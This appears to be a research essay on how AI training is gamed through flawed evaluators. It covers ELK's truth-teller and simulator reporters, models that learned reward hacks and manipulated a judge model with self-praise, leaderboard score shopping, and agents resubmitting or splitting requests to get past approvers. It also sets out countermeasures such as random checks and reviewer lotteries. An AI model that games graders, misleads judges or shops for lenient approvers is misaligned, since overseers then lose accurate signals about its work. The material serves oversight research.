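Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners watch through a camera but can't follow the system's more complicated actions. If one of those actions puts a fake in front of the lens, the owners will think the diamond is safe. But the system has to predict what the camera will show, so its internal calculations must somehow reflect the fake. The researchers ask how to train a *reporter*, an extra component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

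People would grade the reporter's answers, and two kinds of reporter could earn high grades. A truth-teller translates what the system has worked out into human terms. A simulator answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video.

Suppose people grade the answers to 10,000 questions, giving a point for each answer they believe, and good fakes mislead them on 100 questions. The truth-teller earns 9,900 points and the simulator earns 10,000. Both give the same answers to the other 9,900 questions, so adding questions of that kind would never put the truth-teller ahead. If people made no mistakes, both reporters would earn 10,000 points, and the rewards alone would not determine which one training produced.

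The simulator earns more by this arithmetic, but training may not produce it. One reason is that its advantage depends on people's mistakes following a pattern. If people mismarked 1% of answers at random, the simulator could do no better than tell the truth, and both reporters' expected score would be 9,900 points.

The simulator may also be harder to learn, in which case a small difference in reward might not be enough to produce it. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and write that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The error rate in the diamond example above is a hundred times that. They also worry that the simulator could be easier to learn, because imitating a person's reasoning may be simpler than translating everything a very capable system knows.

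People could also decline to mark some answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. If people then skipped the 100 misleading questions, the simulator would lose its advantage over the truth-teller, leaving the two tied.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original argument, considers breaking the tie by rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A simulator might defeat this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary more without becoming more honest.

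### Random errors and learnable errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how much the pattern of an evaluator's errors matters. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers, and added errors to its verdicts. Moderate random errors slowed the training but hardly changed the final result. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

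Wrongly accepting bad answers did more damage. In one version, the checker passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly. But once almost every answer passed, the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the model stopped improving. In another version the word was "python", and the model learned to write something resembling a computer program and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model trained with an accurate checker got 85.6% of problems right, compared with 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python".

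The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that a model's performance could collapse even when the checker initially passed very few wrong answers, because the model learned to produce the kind of wrong answer the checker passed. The model did not learn to use a password that worked only half the time.

Theory gives a reason why random errors do less harm. If *f* is the evaluator's false-positive rate and *m* is the share of good work that it wrongly fails, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

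*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*.

As long as *J* is above zero, good work still gets a higher reward on average than bad work. Flipping 40% of verdicts leaves *J* at 0.2, which should slow learning without reversing it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped. With correct rewards, it reached 76%. The theory is incomplete, though, because a different model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

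Egashira and colleagues invented their checker's errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at errors already present in a set of programming tests and locates them before training begins. Natural errors of this kind can be fairly harmless. In one case that Gupta and Joshi list, leaky tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

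### Over-optimising a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a model is optimized for an imperfect score. The score came from a *reward model*, a program that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels.

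As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the gold judge's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, *α* reflects the early gains, and *β* reflects how quickly the reward model's errors erode them. By this formula, the model's quality falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, which delayed the peak.

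If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing for it would be inefficient but would never make the answers worse. If the noise varied as much as true quality, half of each point gained in score would be a real improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

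More comparisons make the reward model harder to exploit, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a gold judge more than ten times as large. They found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, measured on the scale of *d*². Raising *K* beyond log *M* brings no further improvement and risks making the answers worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

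Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models, because the ones they trained were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Both studies defined true quality as whatever the gold judge preferred, so neither could detect a model that fooled that judge.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered that problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained chat models to answer general requests, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The training judges were smaller models that had learned to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some were simple judges that gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

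Every chat model trained against a simple judge learned to game it. The simple judge's scores approached the maximum, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Gaming took longer to appear with larger simple judges, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it. Giving that judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request did not prevent it either.

The reasoning judges only seemed to solve the problem, because at least one model trained against them got high scores by misleading the gold judge. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from this model, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same trick throughout. The model had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what a good response would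 be, and praised its own answer. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative answers, because the researchers had seen some in early trials. They rewrote the instructions to target this particular trick, but the trick still misled the judge.

The trick also worked on a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored about 90% on creative writing, ahead of much stronger models such as Google's Gemini 2.5, but 39% on harder requests. Another Llama model, which Liu and colleagues trained against a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder requests. Two other chat models from the study did not match the first Llama model's results on the benchmark.

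The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, chat models gamed those judges too, but the gold judge scored their responses low. One explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so a chat model that learns to fool the imitation also learns to fool the original.

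Ordinary tests of the judges would not have revealed the difference. On a fixed set of answers, the simple judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold judge detected the gaming of the simple judge and missed the gaming of the reasoning judge. A gold judge is a useful check only on errors it does not share with the training judge, and in this study people discovered a shared error only by reading the answers.

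### Which flaw does a model find first?

A judge may have many flaws that a model never exploits. Lyu and colleagues propose that the flaw a model exploits first is the one that earns the most rewards at the start of training. They call this quantity *exposure*:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of answers the model produces at each training step, *p* is the share of those answers that follow a particular pattern, and *f* is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. A judge may accept a pattern every time, but if the model never produces it, there is nothing to reward.

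To test this, they trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. The model produced 256 answers per step, and a separate program checked which were actually correct. On its own, the model used the 14 known kinds of exploit they were studying in only 19 of 174,760 answers. They therefore planted these exploits in the examples they used to prepare the model for training, and varied how often each one appeared.

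Two of their runs used the same judge and had one pattern, B, in common:

| Run | Pattern | Share of the model's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In run 1, pattern A earned about 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewards per step at the start. The model exploited A first, although the judge was easier to fool with pattern B. In run 2, the model exploited B first, although it produced C more often. The judge accepted B at the same rate in both runs, so knowing the judge's weaknesses was not enough to predict which pattern the model would exploit first.

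In the main experiment, models exploited a judge's flaw in 12 of 36 runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the flaw they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them and was the pattern the model produced most often in 2. In ten further runs, including the two in the table, the researchers recorded before training which pattern they expected the model to exploit, and they were right in nine. They could also predict roughly when exploitation would begin, because doubling the exposure about halves the wait. For run 1 they predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, and it began at step 60.

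A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. In all three runs on the harder problems, models exploited the judge that was 97.9% accurate. They exploited a related judge, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs.

The evidence is strong for the setting that Lyu and colleagues tested, but they tested only one small model on one kind of problem, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from just three versions of the model. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the preparatory examples in most of the main runs. In six of the additional runs they made up only 3% to 4%, and exposure still identified the right pattern every time.

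### Why only hard problems?

All 12 cases of exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 runs on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no model exploited a flaw. The training method helps to explain this. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, here eight, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight attempts, an accepted attempt has a weight of

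√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

An exploit has a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only accepted attempt in its group of eight. The weight falls to 0.35 if the judge also accepts six of the other attempts, and if the judge accepts all eight, the model learns nothing from the group. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

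An exploit also has to succeed more often than the model's usual attempts. The judge accepted Pattern A 61% of the time but accepted only about 22% of the model's answers to hard problems, so the exploit was a big improvement there. On easy problems, an honest attempt would have done about as well. But the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

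This result suggests that the risk is greatest on tasks the model can't yet do, which is where developers most want training to help, because a model that rarely succeeds by honest means loses little reward by cheating.

### Gaming without a forecast

Repeated rewards taught the models in these runs the exploit, as they had taught the boat-racing program described earlier, so the models did not need to predict a verdict. In the main experiment, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation took hold. By then the model behaved as if it had examined the judge's past verdicts and found a weakness.

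The comparison between the truth-teller and the simulator therefore overstates how much a model must learn to game its overseer. The model doesn't have to learn everything the overseer would believe, because one exploitable error may be enough. But the comparison also leaves out whether the model will come across that error, and the simulator's extra 100 points have no effect on a model that never gives the answers that would earn them.

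Explicit prediction could still make gaming much faster. At the rate the model naturally produced the 14 exploits, it would have been rewarded for them fewer than 0.03 times per step, even if the judge had accepted them all. At that rate, the researchers' timing formula gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps, though this extends the formula far beyond the range they tested, and their runs lasted 300 steps. A model that reasons about its grader, as some current models do, might think of a promising exploit and try it deliberately. Lyu and colleagues did not test such a model. Models can also find exploits without planting, as Liu and colleagues' models did.

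### Finding the weak points first

Overseers can also use exposure to find their own weak points before a model does. They can show the judge a set of known exploits, count how many it accepts, and sample the untrained model to see how often it produces each one. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each estimate, about 5% of what the model produces in one training run. Overseers can then fix the flaw with the highest exposure or change the training problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that easier problems reduced reward hacking, and that evaluators with randomised errors suppressed it at least as well as realistic evaluators of equal or higher accuracy.

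Blocking one exploit may only lead the model to another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the exploit that had prevailed before, and the model began using a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs. Exposure predicts only which exploit emerges first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern emerged later and replaced the first. Once most answers contain the first exploit, a pattern that the judge accepts more often can start to spread.

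Overseers would therefore need to repeat the audit during training, especially because a judge's error rate can change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Even a repeated audit covers only the exploits someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues knew from early trials that models would try to manipulate the judge, and they prepared for it, but they identified the successful trick only by reading the trained model's outputs.

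## Can AI developers or AI agents shop for a lenient evaluator?

AI developers can seek a favorable verdict without fooling the evaluator, much as a plaintiff can file in a friendly court. They can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or hire the evaluator they expect to be most generous. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, could ask again after a refusal.

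### Many versions, one published score

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unnamed versions of a model on Arena and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena also ranks.

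The practice raises scores because each one depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. Suppose a developer tests *K* equally good versions, and this luck moves each score by a typical amount *σ* (the standard deviation). The best score will then exceed the versions' true quality by about 1.5*σ* on average if *K* is 10, 2.0*σ* if it is 27, and 2.2*σ* if it is 50.

Estimates of the gain in points vary widely. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores behind these figures, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects about 10 points for 27 versions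 with 3,464 votes each, the median at launch. Both lower estimates imply a *σ* of about 5 points.

A model with an 11-point lead over another is expected to win less than 52% of the votes between them, but that lead can still change its place in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

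The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that difference may have been real. Arena argues that a good test should help developers find their best model. Choosing a better version isn't gaming, but a developer may also choose a version that suits Arena's voters more than its eventual users. Meta listed a version of Llama 4 customised to win human votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said at the time that Meta should have made this clearer.

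Private testing also gives developers information about the voters. With three versions on the site instead of one, Cohere's share of visitors' prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and a judge model instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in Arena's ranking.

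The gain from choosing among versions may be larger when the evaluator is a judge model rather than human voters. *Hidden Measurement Error* projects a gain of 41 points from 27 versions when one judge model uses one set of instructions, about four times the figure for human voters. Extra votes average out differences between voters but don't remove a single judge's quirks.

### What Arena changed

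Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, but Arena did not adopt this. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules.

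Arena now labels a score from pre-release testing as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release. The developer's choice didn't depend on the new votes, so luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to them. If old and new votes count equally, 3,000 new votes would roughly halve an 11-point gain that came from luck. They would not remove an advantage that comes from matching Arena voters' preferences.

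Two other rules are stricter. A developer that lists a model through early access on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released one differs. Once Arena begins testing a publicly released model, it does not stop the test and always publishes the score.

Another approach, proposed in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), is to correct scores statistically for the "winner's curse", the tendency of a top-ranked score to be too high because luck helped put it there. To test this, the researchers ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks, corrected the scores, and compared them with the same models' scores on the other half. Across 200 random splits per benchmark, the correction substantially reduced the average error. But a correction based on published scores can't account for versions that a developer tested and never disclosed.

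### When the evaluated party pays

Arena also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. That business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October the company also released an index intended to measure how AI departs from human values. Nothing in these reports suggests that customers get better rankings, and the public still casts the votes. But an evaluator that depends for revenue on the companies it evaluates has a reason not to displease them.

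The best-documented example comes from credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans and other debts into securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and divided each one into slices, or *tranches*, with different levels of risk. The issuer of a CDO chose and paid the agencies that rated its tranches. It could leave out an agency it expected to be strict, a practice known as rating shopping.

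If issuers shopped for ratings, tranches rated by only one agency should have performed worse, because the agencies that didn't rate them may have been less favourable. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found this pattern in CDOs backed by other securities. By January 2008, tranches with one rating were more likely to have been downgraded, especially those rated only by Standard & Poor's (S&P), and their downgrades tended to be more severe.

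Earlier evidence for the same conclusion comes from December 2005, when S&P updated its criteria and warned that it might downgrade 35 tranches from 18 deals. S&P alone had rated 14 of those deals, according to NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2010).

Benmelech and Dlugosz call their evidence suggestive. Issuers may have sought a single rating for deals that were weaker or unusual for other reasons, and the data don't show which agencies they approached and rejected. Shopping also can't explain most of the collapse, because Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. They name as one of the main causes of the collapse an overreliance on statistical models that did not account for how a weak economy can make many borrowers default together. A second rating does not help much if both agencies make that mistake.

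### Who chooses the auditors of AI developers?

Illinois has passed the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's safety requirements. One requirement is to follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the developer writes part of the standard that the auditor applies.

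The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law limits the resulting conflict of interest. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have relevant expertise and must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work. Its report must describe its methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the requirements. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

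These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good result, but not from choosing an auditor known for leniency or replacing a strict one the following year. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee is fixed. Under the law, the state does not appoint auditors, and developers do not have to rotate them.

The law makes it harder to hide a bad report by requiring the developer to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state within 30 days of receiving the report. But the law does not mention audits that a developer ends before the report is finished, so a developer might be able to dismiss an auditor whose early findings it disliked and hire another. The state also has no explicit right to an unredacted copy, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

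California and New York give developers more freedom. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, both states' laws require large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but do not require an audit. DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft for a federal law also includes independent audits.

### Asking again after a refusal

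A developer needs time and money to find a new auditor, but an agent can repeat a request in seconds. If an evaluator wrongly passes bad work with probability *f* and judges every attempt afresh, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Evaluator wrongly passes | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of bad work | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% |
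| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

The same formula applies to an agent that asks several approvers once each, if they have the same error rate and make their mistakes independently. If three approvers each wrongly pass 20% of bad requests, the agent has a 49% chance of getting a bad request approved by at least one of them.

The agent does not need to predict anything to benefit. Random errors protect an evaluator against prediction but expose it to repetition.

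If the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same work, resubmitting it achieves nothing. An evaluator that always passes a particular 20% of bad requests and always refuses the rest will still have passed only 20% after ten attempts. Real evaluators may be only partly consistent. Suppose 40% of bad requests are borderline and pass half the time, while the others never pass. The evaluator still wrongly passes 20% on the first attempt, but after ten attempts it will have passed nearly all the borderline requests, or about 40% of the total.

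An agent can also change its request after each refusal, which helps even against a consistent evaluator because each verdict reveals a little about what will pass. Repeated scores can similarly reveal information about secret test questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI competition that had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk that developers had gradually fitted their systems to those tasks without seeing them.

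Repeated requests may also make a human approver less attentive, as seemed to happen in Anthropic's coding study. But the earlier requests in that study were routine, so it doesn't show how people respond when an agent keeps repeating a request they have refused.

### Making a verdict stick

The simplest countermeasure is to give each item one binding verdict. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this. Contestants can repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final result depends on their scores on the other part, which Kaggle reveals only at the end.

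The main drawback of binding verdicts is that they rule out honest appeals. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of good work and wrongly passes 20% of bad work, and receives 90 good pieces and 10 bad ones. If its verdicts are final, it rejects 18 good pieces and passes 2 bad ones. If every rejected piece gets one more try with an equally fallible evaluator, the number of good pieces rejected falls to 3.6 on average, but the number of bad pieces passed rises to 3.6.

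The second try therefore lets through 14.4 more good pieces and 1.6 more bad ones. Banning second tries is worthwhile only if passing a bad piece does more than nine times as much harm as refusing a good one. That could easily be true of commands that might delete a company's data, but probably not of essays.

Sending appeals to a more accurate evaluator is a better compromise. If the second evaluator errs 2% of the time, the average number of good pieces still refused falls to 0.36, and the appeals let through only 0.16 more bad ones. The second evaluator has to review 26 of the 100 pieces, which could be expensive if it is a human expert. People who submit good work also wait longer for approval.

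Evaluators can also attach each refusal to the item, which makes it harder for an agent to find a later reviewer who doesn't know about the refusal. But a reviewer who does know may defer to it even when it was wrong, so an honest author may not get an independent second review.

Someone also has to decide when two items are the same. An agent could split a forbidden command into two harmless-looking ones, much as the lawyers in Alabama refiled their case with different plaintiffs. Small changes will get around a system that matches only exact copies, but a system that matches too broadly will count an old refusal against someone who has fixed the problem.

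If developers disclose every attempt, readers can allow for luck without a limit on the number of tries. A reader who knew that a developer had tested 27 equally good versions, with a *σ* of 5 points, could subtract about 10 points from the best score. But competitors would also learn about unreleased models, and developers may test less if every poor result becomes public. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing, and suggest combining disclosure with a public limit, such as three versions at a time for each developer.

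An evaluator appointed by a third party would have no incentive to please the developer in order to be rehired, especially if the third party also controlled the payment. Researchers have tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and a similar fee could pay for auditors.

The appointing body would need enough expertise to recognise a competent auditor, and a poor choice could affect every developer the body covers. Developers would have to give confidential material to auditors they did not choose. They would probably want a right to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, which is reasonable. But if they could object without giving a reason, they could keep rejecting auditors until they got a lenient one.

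## Does choosing the overseer at random make gaming harder?

A body that appoints overseers could choose them by lottery, so that nobody can lobby for a lenient one. It could also choose at random which pieces of work to check.

### Checking at random

Game theorists study random checks with a model called the *inspection game*. Suppose an agent gains 1 from cheating that nobody sees and loses 9 if a check catches it. If the overseer checks each case with probability *p*, cheating earns the agent on average

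(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*.

The expected payoff from cheating is negative once *p* exceeds 10%. An agent that weighs its gains against its losses will then behave in every case, even though the overseer checks only about one in ten. If the overseer instead announces that it will check every tenth case, it does about the same number of checks, but the agent behaves only in those cases and cheats in the rest.

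The 10% figure depends on the penalty and on how reliably checks catch cheating. If the agent loses only 1 when caught, the overseer has to check half of all cases. If the overseer refuses bad requests without any other penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying, so random checks do not deter it at any rate below 100%. With the original penalty, if each check catches cheating only half the time, the overseer must check 20% of cases, and if each catches it less than 10% of the time, even checking every case is not enough.

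An overseer who checks at random is using a *mixed strategy*, choosing between actions with set probabilities. To see why both sides might do this, suppose that each check costs the overseer 1 and stops any cheating it finds, while each undetected cheat costs the overseer 20. If the agent never cheated, the overseer would save money by not checking. If the overseer never checked, the agent would always cheat. So no outcome is stable if both sides act predictably. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the overseer checks 10% of cases and the agent cheats in 5%. At that rate of cheating, skipping a check costs the overseer an average of 5% × 20 = 1, the same as carrying it out.

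The overseer can do better by publicly committing to a checking rate. If the agent believes that the overseer will check 11% of cases, it stops cheating, and the overseer's average cost falls from 1 per case to 0.11. The agent can know the rate, as long as it can't tell which cases the overseer will check. But the commitment has to be credible, because once the cheating stops, the overseer is tempted to stop checking.

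### Choosing the reviewer at random

Random checks deter only the kinds of cheating that the reviewer can detect. Choosing the reviewer at random can help when some reviewers detect what others miss.

Suppose a lottery picks reviewer *j* with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*, and reviewer *j* passes a piece of bad work *x* with probability *e<sub>j</sub>*(*x*). The work's overall chance of passing is

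*S*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* *e<sub>j</sub>*(*x*).

An author who knows the reviewers' habits but not the result of the draw will submit the *x* that makes this sum largest. Suppose reviewer A skims and passes any very short report, while reviewer B is impressed by length and passes any very long one. Neither can spot invented data in a report of normal length.

| Bad report | Reviewer A passes it | Reviewer B passes it | Chance of passing if a coin toss picks the reviewer |
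|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Very long | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Normal length, invented data | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the reviewers' only blind spots were about length, an author who knew the reviewer in advance would succeed every time, and the coin toss would cut the author's success rate to 50%. But the reviewers also share a blind spot about data, so the author can get past either reviewer by inventing data, and the coin toss makes no difference.

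The gain in the first two rows also depends on the fact that a report can't be both very short and very long. If A instead passed any report with charts, and B passed any report with a long bibliography, the author could include both and pass every time. So the reviewers have to disagree about the same piece of work, not just have different weaknesses.

In general, an author who knows who will judge can choose the best trick for each reviewer, while an author facing a lottery has to choose one trick for all of them. The second author can never do better, since

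max<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* *e<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ≤ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q<sub>j</sub>* max<sub>*x*</sub> *e<sub>j</sub>*(*x*),

and the two do equally well if a single trick is the best one against every reviewer.

The odds of the lottery also matter, because a less reliable reviewer can help if the lottery picks that reviewer rarely enough. Suppose reviewer A passes very short reports 90% of the time, reviewer B passes very long ones 30% of the time, and neither has any other weakness. If a coin toss decides between them, a very short report passes 45% of the time, which is worse than the 30% a very long report would get from B alone. If the lottery instead picks A a quarter of the time and B the rest, each trick works only 22.5% of the time.

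As with court lotteries, these figures hold only if the author can't withdraw a rejected report and draw again.

### A lottery among pollution auditors

In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit, and normally each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants that changed the system for about half of them in four ways:

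1. A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work. Plants outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000, probably too little for a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Auditors knew about the 20% but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
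4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors often reported numbers just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings at the same plants. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution also fell, mainly at the plants that had been polluting the most.

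Plants in the scheme received all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer weaker evidence about the individual changes. Reported pollution in the scheme jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The repeat readings may also have mattered. Late in the experiment, engineers unexpectedly began repeating readings at plants outside the scheme, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at those plants. The improvement wasn't simply due to the scheme attracting more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one.

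No similar evidence isolates the effect of the lottery. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other changes would have had less effect without it, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought an auditor customers. But that benefit comes from taking the choice away from the plant, which an honest official could also have done by assigning auditors by hand. The plants knew who their auditor was, and auditors arranged their visits in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence for no longer letting plants choose their auditors, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty about the reviewer makes blind spots harder to exploit. The unannounced repeat readings come closer to the inspection game, although in the first year nobody had specified a penalty for failing them.

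### Rigging the lottery

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, a customs computer system is supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, with some allowance for workload. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) tested whether it did in *Corruption in Customs* by looking for inspectors who were paired with particular brokers, the agents who file declarations for importers, more often than chance would explain.

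An honest lottery makes this test possible because it sets how often each broker should be matched with each inspector. If a broker files 160 declarations and 16 equally busy inspectors share them at random, each inspector should get about ten. It would be practically impossible for one inspector to get 40 by chance. If an official assigned cases by judgement instead, they could always explain the 40 by saying that the inspector suited that broker's goods.

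About 10% of declarations had gone to inspectors in breach of the lottery. They carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme these declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, and the port as a whole 3% more. They observed no bribes but think brokers were paying computer staff or the port's manager to get the inspectors they wanted. The problem didn't show in ordinary performance figures because the inspectors most involved received the most valuable declarations, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues even while overlooking fraud.

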